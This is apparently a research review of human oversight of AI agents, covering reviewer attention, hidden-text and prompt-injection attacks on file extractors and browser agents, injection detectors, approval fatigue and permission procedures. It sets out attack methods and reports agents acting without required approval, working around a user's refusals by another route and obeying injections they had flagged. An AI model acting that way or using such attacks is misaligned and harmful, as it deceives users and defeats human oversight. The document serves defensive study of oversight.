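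People differ in how they look at pages. Some participants in the UEyes recordings said they started with the images, and others said they started with the text. Strauch, Hoogerbrugge and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency models perform best for women's and young adults' fixations*, tested saliency models on a diverse group of people who all looked at the same picture. The models were most accurate for women and for people aged 18 to 29. Those groups may be overrepresented in the data behind such models. In UEyes, for instance, 43 of the 66 people recruited were women, and the average age was 27. A bank's reviewers might have a quite different mix of ages and genders.

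Records of a person's earlier reading can improve predictions a little. When Deng and colleagues let their network learn individual readers' habits, its score for predicting the next fixation improved by about 7% on Chinese sentences. That version works only for people whose eye movements were in its training data.

Staub and colleagues found that slower readers caught more errors, and so did students who answered more of the ordinary comprehension questions correctly. Both correlations were 0.32, so each explains about a tenth of the variation in how many errors people caught. A manager could use this as weak evidence about who is likely to catch more errors over many pages, but not to decide whether someone noticed a particular sentence.

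### How to test a forecast

None of these studies tested a forecast of what real reviewers would miss. Researchers could do so by adding forecasts to the direct test described earlier, in which reviewers judge a mix of clean pages and pages with planted text.

The researchers would vary each planted passage's position, wording and type of problem. For example, the same restocking fee would appear near the top of the page for some reviewers and in the ninth paragraph for others. A separate team should use the forecasting model to place some passages where it predicts nobody will look, since an attacker could do the same.

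Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would publish how likely a reviewer is to look at each passage and how likely they are to catch a problem in it. This would stop the researchers from adjusting the model to fit the results. They should also publish forecasts from simple rules, such as "people miss more towards the bottom of the page", because a complicated model is only worth using if it predicts better than those rules.

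The reviewers would be people whose data was not used to build the model. They would judge each page, mark anything that worried them and explain why. An eye tracker would show whether they looked at the passage containing the problem, their explanation would show whether they recognised the problem, and their decision would show whether they acted on it. Some reviewers should work without an eye tracker, in case using one makes people more careful.

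One way to score the forecasts is to average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for caught, 0 for missed) over all cases. Lower scores are better. Suppose reviewers catch half of the passages 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Forecasting 30% for every passage would score 0.21. A model that correctly separated the two groups, forecasting 10% for one and 50% for the other, would score 0.17.

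The hardest choice is how many passages to plant. In a second experiment, Staub and colleagues added 20 sentences with obvious grammatical errors, and a new group of students rejected 35.5% of the subtle ones, up from 22%. Many planted passages could put reviewers on alert in the same way and make them look better than they would be at work. But if passages are rare, the experiment has to be large. Suppose 300 reviewers each check 50 pages, with one planted passage per reviewer. If the experiment uses 20 different passages, 15 reviewers see each one. If three of the 15 caught a passage, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 7% to 45%. The researchers could still compare the forecasts across all 300 cases, but they could say little about any single passage.

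Forecasts for individual reviewers would be even harder to test. They would have to be more accurate than the average for each passage, on pages the reviewer had not seen before, and testing this requires several planted passages per person. By the third or fourth passage, the reviewer may well have worked out what the experiment is about.

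## Can an interface show reviewers what matters to the agent?

An interface could point reviewers to the text that matters, even if no one can reliably predict what they will miss. It could show the text the model received next to the page a person sees. It could remove text that the page doesn't display before the model reads it, or mark that text for the reviewer. It could also highlight the passages that influenced an action, or track the reviewer's eyes and draw attention to places they haven't looked. Most tests of these designs have measured software, and the few that involved people were small.

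### The model's text beside the page

At each step, the harness could save a copy of the text it passes to the model and show it in a panel beside the page. If the agent on the lamp page was reading HTML, the panel would contain the hidden sentence about the £65 model. This would raise "displayed" from zero to one for that sentence.

The panel has to show a copy of the actual input, because the same file can reach different models as different text. AI products usually read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files through an extractor, a program that turns the file into text. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) examined ten common extractors and found 19 kinds of location in these files where at least one extractor passes on text that people can't see, and 12 where at least one drops text that people can see.

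Li then built five misleading files and gave each one ten times to four chat assistants and four coding agents, in their October 2026 versions. A trial counted as misled if the answer matched the attacker's version and didn't mention any discrepancy.

| What the file did | Example | Trials misled |
|---|---|---|
| Added text people can't see | A claim to hold a security certification | 65% |
| Put visible text where extractors may drop it | A footer limiting a pump to 80 psi | 58% |
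| Changed how a value appears | A total stored as 1,000,000, which Excel displays as $1,000 | 88% |
| Changed the reading order | Text boxes moved slightly on a slide | 50% |
| Hid part of a word | A hidden "un" before "authorized" | 61% |

None of the files contained an instruction to the AI, so a search for suspicious commands would have found nothing. How the file reached the model made a large difference. The files misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials but Claude Code in only 24%. Coding agents also choose their tools afresh each time, so the same agent may receive different text from the same file. A reviewer who converts the file later may therefore be checking text that the agent never received.

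*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes a similar problem in PDFs, where the extracted text can differ from the page a user inspected even if the file contains no hidden text.

Reviewers can't rely on the model to catch such a mismatch. When Li gave three current models the extracted text of the spreadsheet, none flagged the total of 1,000,000. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items, but the extractor had also output those at a thousand times their displayed values, so the sum matched. Google's coding agent Antigravity did better because it inspected the file's formatting, and it often reported that the cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000.

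The main problem with showing reviewers the model's text is its length. In the office tasks that Enomoto and colleagues used, the accessibility tree alone averaged 6,720 tokens per step. That much ordinary English would take about 20 minutes to read, and an agent may take dozens of steps. Nine of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found Magentic-UI's plans, explanations and screenshots wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps, even though that display doesn't include the full text of the pages.

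A shorter alternative is to list only the differences, as Li's tool, Prism, can do for Office files. It uses the rules of the file format to work out what a person would see, compares this with the extractor's output, and reports hidden text, missing text, changed formats and changed order.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of reviewers would notice the lamp page's hidden sentence in a panel showing the whole input, and 70% would notice it in a short list of differences. If 80% of those who notice it recognise the problem, and 80% of those stop the agent, reviewers would stop it in about 3% of cases with the full panel (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8) and about 45% with the list. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures. The tests of Prism used models' answers and involved no reviewers.

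A list of differences would also include harmless ones. Excel users often display figures in thousands, so an honest budget could trigger the same warning as a deceptive one. Prism's comparison ignores whole lines that have swapped places, because many ordinary slides would otherwise trigger it, so it misses some of the reordering attacks. No comparison of this kind would list a fake customer review that recommends the £65 lamp, because the review is in both versions.

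### Removing or marking undisplayed text

Prism can also replace the extractor, so that the model receives only what a person would see. The reviewer then has less to catch, because hidden text no longer reaches the agent. This doesn't raise any of the four factors in the formula.

Li tested this on 28 more files with three models. The models gave misleading answers in all 84 trials with an ordinary extractor and in none of the 84 with Prism. That is a strong result for the tricks Prism was built to handle, but it still has gaps, such as not yet reading the text in Excel charts. For slides, it has to draw the file in two programs and compare the results, which is much slower.

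Removal also discards useful information besides the labels that web agents rely on. Even in a spreadsheet that isn't meant to deceive, an agent may need the stored total of 1,000,000, because the displayed "$1,000" is misleading if the sheet has no note that the figures are in thousands. Marking the text keeps it available to the agent and lets the reviewer judge it, but gives the reviewer more to check.

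*PhantomLint* (2025) reduces the number of marks by looking only for hidden text that resembles a prompt. For each block of text in a document, it does the following:

1. It picks out any phrases that look like instructions to an AI model.
2. It finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and draws that area as an image.
3. It uses character recognition to read the words in the image.
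4. It reports any suspicious phrase that is in the document's text but missing from the image.

The area has to be small because a visible copy of the same phrase elsewhere on the page could hide the mismatch. The tool flags only phrases that are both suspicious and hidden, so it shouldn't flag every image description. But it would miss the lamp page's hidden "express" delivery setting because that isn't an instruction.

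Code hosts already mark some hidden text. Unicode, the standard computers use to represent text, includes invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text. A programmer can use them to make code look different from what the computer will run. In 2021 GitHub, where many programmers store and review code, announced a *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, which covers the direction-changing characters. GitHub (2025) added a broader warning about hidden Unicode text, noting that code can appear one way and be interpreted another, "especially by AI". It advises reviewers to open the file in an editor that displays the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that they are needed.

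Such a warning can miss lookalike characters. In the same month, someone proposed a change to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that replaced an ordinary letter with a Unicode character that looked identical. Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue* quotes a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saying that none of the project's reviewers or automatic checks noticed. In a web address, a swap like this could send users to a different site.

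Some reviewers may well have looked straight at the letter on the screen, but nobody could have recognised the problem by eye. GitHub's new warning didn't help because the letter wasn't hidden. In an update to *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), Stenberg wrote that GitHub was working on a fix.

Curl now has software that checks every character in its files. This is practical because most of curl's text uses only the basic English character set, so an unexpected character is unusual. In a project with comments in Greek or Russian, a rule that flagged every character outside that set would raise constant false alarms. The usefulness of such a check therefore depends on how common harmless matches are.

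### Automatic flags

Software can also flag text that is fully displayed but looks like an attack. A flag mainly makes the text more likely to be "looked at", and may make it more likely to be "recognised" if it explains what is wrong. The strongest recent evidence on how well such flags work comes from BrowseSafe++, a benchmark Chen and colleagues published in October 2026.

The dataset contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, each consisting of a page with an injection and the same page without it. Most of the injections (32,187) come from pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026, and the rest come from an earlier benchmark. Every page is included in all four views.

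The researchers asked 16 models to identify the injected pages among 18,350 test pages. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs. The table shows F1 scores and false-positive rates for the trained detector and four leading models. F1 combines the share of injected pages that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and reaches 100 only if both are perfect.

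| Detector | HTML: F1 | HTML: false positives | Markdown: F1 | Markdown: false positives | Tree: F1 | Tree: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.35% | 93.3 | 7.4% | 93.0 | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% | 91.3 | 15.1% | 91.6 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% | 89.0 | 21.2% | 89.7 | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 | 22.7% | 90.1 | 19.2% | 90.7 | 17.5% |
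| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% | 84.9 | 3.8% | 84.4 | 4.8% |

The general-purpose models traded one kind of error for the other. With HTML, GPT-6 Astra caught about 96.5% of injections but wrongly flagged one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged one in 25 but missed about a fifth of the injections. The trained detector caught 98% with far fewer false alarms and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $19 for the leading models.

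The view also affected which attacks the models caught. In Markdown, the detection rate fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that tried to change the agent's role or preferences, or claimed to offer it a tool. It fell by only 4 points for explicit commands to ignore previous instructions. A flag based on Markdown may therefore miss the kind of text a reviewer is also likely to overlook.

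On screenshots, a second version of the trained detector scored 93.3 with 6.1% false positives. The best of the four general-purpose models tested scored 78.7 with 28% false positives, but all four were small or cheap. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats action-related words and unusual smoothness in the image as warning signs. It takes under two seconds per page, but its F1 was only 75 on a different set of attacks.

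The BrowseSafe++ results warrant caution because Perplexity, which co-wrote the paper with researchers at Purdue and Rutgers, has a commercial interest in browser agents, and because the trained detector had the advantage of learning from pages built in the same way as the test pages. The researchers made sure that every injection appeared in all four views. If one didn't, they moved it to another part of the page, and after three failed attempts they dropped the pair. This makes the views easier to compare, but it means the benchmark can't measure how often a real injection disappears from a screenshot or a Markdown conversion.

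It also contains mostly explicit commands. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 other detectors and found that they largely failed when an attack contained no explicit instruction or changed an image too subtly for people to notice. Combining several detectors caught more attacks but slightly increased false alarms.

Recognising an injection also doesn't stop a model from obeying it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the injected pages and compared the results with the same models' answers when asked to look for attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as a detector. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%. A developer should therefore run the detector as a separate check before the agent acts.

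### How often a flag is right

Half the pages in the benchmark contain an injection, but only a tiny proportion of pages on the real web do. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, an agent that read a million pages as HTML would encounter about 1,000 injected pages.

| | GPT-6 Astra | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Injected pages flagged, out of 1,000 | 965 | 980 |
| Clean pages flagged, out of 999,000 | 142,857 | 13,487 |
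| Share of flags that are right | 0.7% | 7% |

Only about one in 15 of the better detector's flags is correct. Improving its detection rate would hardly change this, because it already catches nearly everything. For half its flags to be correct, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, roughly a fourteenth of its current rate.

At Khodayari and colleagues' figure of eight injected pages per million, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 1,700 false alarms for every injection it caught. Agents don't visit pages at random, though, so they may encounter injections at a different rate. The false-positive rate on ordinary pages could also be higher or lower, because the benchmark's clean pages are copies of pages that attracted an attack.

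The flags would still save a lot of work. Reviewers would check about 14,500 pages instead of a million, and those pages would contain 98% of the injections. But 93% of the flagged pages would be clean, and the research on rare targets and repeated warnings suggests that reviewers would soon start dismissing flags. The detector also flags whole pages, so reviewers would still have to find the suspicious sentence. A useful interface would quote that sentence so that reviewers could rule out a false alarm in a few seconds.

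### Highlighting what influenced the agent

Influence highlighting marks text that changed what the agent did, whereas a detector flags text that resembles an attack. Software would run the removal test on each passage and colour the ones that most influenced the action. Reviewers would then be more likely to look at the passages behind a decision. On the lamp page, the highlighting could pick out a friendly customer review that led the agent to choose the £65 lamp, even though the review contains no command. If the influential passage isn't displayed on the rendered page, there is nothing to highlight, so the interface would also need a panel showing the text the model received.

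Highlighting would help much less with information the agent ignored. If the agent never took the restocking fee into account, removing the fee would not change its decision, so the sentence would stay unmarked. The highlights could even draw the reviewer's attention away from the one passage that should have changed the decision.

Nobody seems to have tested highlights based on measured influence with people who supervise agents. Two experiments used highlights that a model or the researchers had chosen. In both, people worked faster but did not get better at catching errors.

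In the larger study, reported in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students judged a model's answers to questions about arithmetic or a short text. Half the answers were wrong, and students had up to two minutes per question. Some students saw plain answers, while others saw coloured highlights linking facts in the question to the statements in the answer that used them. The model had chosen these highlights itself.

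| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72% | 55% |

The highlights seem to have made answers more believable, whether or not they were right. From these figures, students with highlights would make fewer mistakes overall as long as the model was wrong less than about a quarter of the time. If it was wrong in 10 answers out of 100, they would judge 82 of the 100 correctly, compared with 78 without highlights. But they would accept between four and five of the wrong answers instead of about three. For a reviewer whose job is to catch a bad payment, that increase matters more than the better overall score.

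The other experiment is closer to supervising an agent. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge finished answers, they were comparing three ways to summarise the agent's work:

- A flowchart of the agent's steps. People judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly.
- A written summary with links to the evidence. They judged 52% correctly.
- A checklist of the task's requirements, along with the assumptions the agent had made. They judged 65% correctly, but took the longest.

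Each design came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. But the checklist plausibly has an advantage because it can show what is missing. One participant ranked it first because it was the only design that showed what the agent failed to find. On the lamp page, a list of assumptions might include "The customer wants the protection plan", which is much easier to object to than a ticked box in small grey type.

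The researchers then built the checklist into Magentic-UI. Clicking on a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the original, a difference that could easily be chance.

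The paper's averages also imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small improvement came entirely from accepting more right answers. They took 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the old one.

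This experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit. It had only 12 participants, and many did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. The highlights also came from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement it had wrongly recorded as complete still got a green tick. Measured influence would avoid that error because it doesn't depend on the agent's account, but people might trust it too much for the same reason.

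### Text without a highlight

Highlighting could also make people neglect the rest of the page. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which tested a tool that highlights faulty arguments in web pages, reports that one participant worried about this. The paper links the concern to the implied truth effect, in which people who see warnings on some content overestimate the accuracy of unlabelled content. If an interface highlights an advert on the lamp page, the reviewer may assume that the returns terms are fine.

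The direct evidence on reading is limited and mixed. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) notes that only a few eye-tracking studies have examined highlighted text. In one of them, readers also looked at important words that had no highlight. So readers don't necessarily ignore unmarked text, but a word that is important to an article's main idea may not be important to a reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which good highlights sped up decisions and poor ones made people less accurate.

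Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw something similar in their new interface. Selecting one item hid the highlights for the others, and one participant kept forgetting to deselect it. Many participants also checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Neither observation proves that the highlights made participants neglect other parts, and nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers miss more unmarked problems when an interface highlights others.

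*An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) describes a related approach, which changes the appearance of a whole text to make it easier to skim. Such a display could help a reviewer get through a long page, but it would carry the same risk. If the software emphasised the page's main message, it would probably play down the restocking fee.

One possible remedy, suggested in *Iffy-Or-Not*, is to delay the highlights and encourage readers to engage with the text before they consider its faults. Reviewers would then lose some of the time that highlighting saves. An interface could also state what it has not checked, with a note such as "No scan for charges or contract terms", but reviewers could easily overlook a note that short.

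### Cues when a reviewer has not looked

An interface could track where a reviewer looks and mark only the passages they have missed, instead of marking the same passages for everyone. This directly targets the "looked at" factor. It should also distract reviewers less, because someone who has already looked at the protection plan would get no cue about it.

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested such a system with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, using three drones and four large displays. An eye tracker watched where they looked on the main map. If a student didn't look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important event, such as the loss of a drone, the system showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box.

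Each student did one mission with the cues and one without, in either order. Their score depended on the convoy's remaining health, the time they took, and how many late air strikes they reported. They scored higher on average with the cues, but the difference was clear only among students who did the mission without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both missions.

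Practice probably explains part of this. Students who had the cues second benefited from both practice and the cues, while for the others, practice favored the condition without cues. If practice helped both groups equally, averaging the groups cancels out its effect, and the higher average with cues suggests that they did help. Alternatively, cues may help only people who already know the task, which would make them less useful to a new reviewer. An experiment that gave each person only one condition could help settle this.

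It's also unclear how the cues worked, because 88% of the students said they hadn't noticed them. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues weren't annoying, and suggest that people may have used them without being aware of it. That is possible, but because so few students reported noticing the cues, it's harder to be confident that the cues caused the improvement. The cues also didn't reliably shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption.

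Using this system on web pages would be harder. The simulation's designers knew in advance which events mattered, but on a web page a detector or influence measure would have to choose the important passages, and the cues would reflect its mistakes. If it chose too many passages, the cues could lose their value. Jei and colleagues cite a study of image analysis in which people identified the essential elements better when a display highlighted only the most relevant ones than when it highlighted every person and vehicle.

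Eye tracking also has practical limits. The researchers had to discard two students' missions with cues because they couldn't calibrate the tracker, and visual cues don't work on someone who is looking away from the screen. A browser could track reading more crudely, without a camera, by recording whether the ninth paragraph of the returns terms had appeared on the reviewer's screen. If the agent was about to buy the lamp and the reviewer had never scrolled that far, the interface could quote the sentence about the fee next to the "approve" button.

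Both versions can detect only that text was on the screen or that someone looked at it. In the convoy mission, looking at the right part of the map was often enough to see that a drone was gone. A reviewer has to read the restocking fee and work out how it affects the purchase, but a quick glance at the sentence would cancel the cue before they had done either.

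## Which review procedures catch more?

How many problems a reviewer catches depends on the display and on the review procedure, which determines how often they have to decide, what they have to answer, and whether anyone else checks. Most agents ask the user to approve actions one at a time, and in the largest test so far, people approved most of the dangerous ones. Asking less often saves effort, but there is little evidence that it helps people catch more. Giving them better information with each request seems to help more.

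### Approving one action at a time

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval requests in 15 of 21 agent products. They argue that no existing safeguard gives strong protection for little effort, though they ranked the safeguards by judgement, not measurement. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and describe a similar choice between frequent requests and automatic review that the user can barely see or control. One of the five, the Claude chatbot, approved creating an email draft without asking the user, who had selected "Needs approval".

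The main worry about frequent requests is approval fatigue, in which people scrutinise each request less as requests become more frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the agent asked, but the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. Six reports fall into both groups.

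A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, and the request doesn't show what effects that will have.

These counts can't measure how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when a user reads a request and sensibly refuses it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied everyday habits in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to overrate their own diligence.

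Most of them (77%) also said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is sensible, but it only works if reviewers can see the risk in the request.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Similarly, if a shopper refuses to pay £42 for the lamp, the agent may not know whether they object to the protection plan, the price or the shop.

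The best measurement of what people catch comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

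Approval fatigue predicts that decline, but part of it could have another cause. People who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the later group may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with automatic review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so a developer at work might do better. But even if developers caught twice as many as the testers did, they would still approve nearly three quarters of the dangerous commands.

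In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people engage more with a plan than with another single command.

### Restricted environments

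An agent can ask for permission less often if it works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and websites it can reach, and doesn't need permission for anything inside those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use.

However, in 41 of the 290 reports, sandboxes either blocked legitimate tasks or left files inside them unprotected. When a sandbox blocks a command, many agents ask to run it again outside, and users who tire of these requests turn the sandbox off.

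Zhong and colleagues built an alternative called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts or discards them, so the agent can work freely in the meantime. The user must still approve the agent's access before it reads files in sensitive places, because nobody can undo a password leak.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS made 0.4 requests per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini. Codex, which normally runs in a sandbox, also made 0.4.

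A second test used 11 ordinary-looking commands that secretly damaged files. After each command, YoloFS gave the agent a summary of what had changed, and in eight cases the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. One script copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the original source code, which the agent considered normal. Those changes were still waiting for the user's final review, but the test included no users, so we don't know how many people would have caught them.

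Part of the effort therefore moves to the end of the task, when the user has a longer list of changes to read. A shopping agent could similarly fill the basket and have the user review it once before payment.

### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce requests is to let users decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, including an airport trip. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

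| Procedure | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user sets four rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action did. They also didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

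Each rule covered one kind of action, such as spending money, and could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never". People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When an unrequested action then came up, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who had to approve or reject every action.

Part of that gap exists because anyone who chose "never" for a category got no requests about it, and those were presumably the strictest people. But this can't explain why the rules blocked less overall. People may have felt their rules already protected them, though the experiment didn't test that. Yan also added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

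An unrequested action can still be welcome. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many would consider helpful.

The middle row is probably the most informative about approval fatigue. The model passed people all seven unrequested actions and only three others, so they could have refused seven of the ten requests they received. Yet they blocked no more than people who had to judge all 18 actions. A session of 18 requests may be too short to cause much fatigue, but the result gives reason not to assume that people will judge the remaining requests well once software removes the harmless ones.

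Rules did help when they left nothing for a reviewer to decide. The "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, and nobody had to notice the actions for this to work. Similarly, if a shopper set a firm limit of £40, the agent could not pay £42, however the shop presented the protection plan.

### What a request leaves out

Suppose the hidden sentence on the lamp page leads an agent to choose the £65 model. The agent then asks, "Buy brass desk lamp, £65?" The request states the purchase but not the page content that prompted it. The user might object to the price, but nothing in the request suggests that somebody manipulated the agent. If the agent added that cheaper lamps were out of stock, the user might well approve.

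*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even the action looks innocent. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Planted instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

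They propose a request that shows the user's original instruction next to the likely consequence, here that the auditor would receive a file made from the full invoice rows. Separate software works this out by recording where each file's contents came from, without relying on the agent's account. The request links to the evidence and leaves the user to decide whether the action breaks the instruction.

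The researchers tested four kinds of request with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
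| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two versions contained the same facts, so comparing them measures the effect of stating the consequence. After adjustment, stating it improved results by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It probably helps, but a larger study could still find that it doesn't. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either version.

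Stating consequences in a request also slows users down and leads them to refuse more harmless requests. Suppose one request in 100 were unsafe and the rates in the table stayed the same. Out of 1,000 requests, users would approve two or three of the ten unsafe ones with consequences stated, compared with five or six with a short description. But they would also refuse about 140 harmless requests instead of about 80, and would spend nearly five hours longer deciding. The real benefit might be smaller, since people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. It therefore makes sense to keep these fuller requests for actions such as payments, deletions and sending files to other people.

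### Two readers

A company could also have two people check the same page independently, which is called double reading. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence for rare targets as mixed. One earlier study found that a second reader reduced the extra misses that rarity causes, while another did not. They also warn that double reading may cost too much in practice.

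A second reader adds more when the two readers miss different problems. Suppose each catches 40% of problems. If their misses are independent, both miss a problem 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64%. If they miss exactly the same problems, together they still catch only 40%.

Real readers probably fall in between, because most people neglect similar parts of a page. Suppose half the problems are near the top of the lamp page, where each reader catches 70% of them, and half are in the ninth paragraph of the returns terms, where each catches 10%.

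| | Near the top | Ninth paragraph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Two readers, both starting at the top | 91% | 19% | 55% |
| Two readers, one starting at the bottom | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The last row optimistically assumes that starting at the bottom exactly reverses a reader's strengths. But it shows why two readers should work differently. With the same effort, a pair with different habits can catch more than a pair whose misses are independent.

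Double reading also increases false alarms. If each reader wrongly stops 10% of harmless actions, their errors are independent, and either can stop the agent, the pair will wrongly stop 19%.

Judging roughly from Anthropic's figures, a person who clicks through the same requests as an automatic reviewer adds hardly any protection. The software let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. They caught 13.6% of the commands overall, so they would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been independent of the software's. People and software evidently tended to miss the same commands. Together they would have blocked 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the software alone.

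### Changing the order

How much it helps to have reviewers start in different places depends on how strongly order affects what they find. The best data on this comes from code review, because review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically.

In an experiment with 106 people, *First Come First Served* (2022) placed two unrelated defects in two files and switched which file came first. Order made no difference for one defect. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so if half the reviewers found the defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

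The effect looks smaller in ordinary projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 sets of code changes from 182 projects and found that 56.7% of files in first position later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. That small difference may not come from order alone, because a file's alphabetical position can reflect what kind of file it is, and only large changes have a thirtieth file.

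Each additional file under review also cut by about 8.7% the odds that any given file received a comment. But files that got more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on complicated code. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of how well someone reviewed the work.

For a single reviewer, changing the order of the items mostly moves the misses to another part of the page, but that still helps if the riskiest items go first. On the lamp page, an interface could list the total, the ticked boxes and the returns fee before the product description. Varying the order also makes an attack harder to plan, since an attacker who knows that reviewers work alphabetically can give a malicious file a name beginning with "z" so that it is read last.

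### Planted test items

Airports regularly test X-ray screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system notifies them that it was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this lets screeners see threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance.

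Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve the search for real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for the letter T among Ls, and a T was present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In one condition, students also did 50 extra trials with feedback on whether a T had been there. This helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. They also searched a little longer before deciding there was no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

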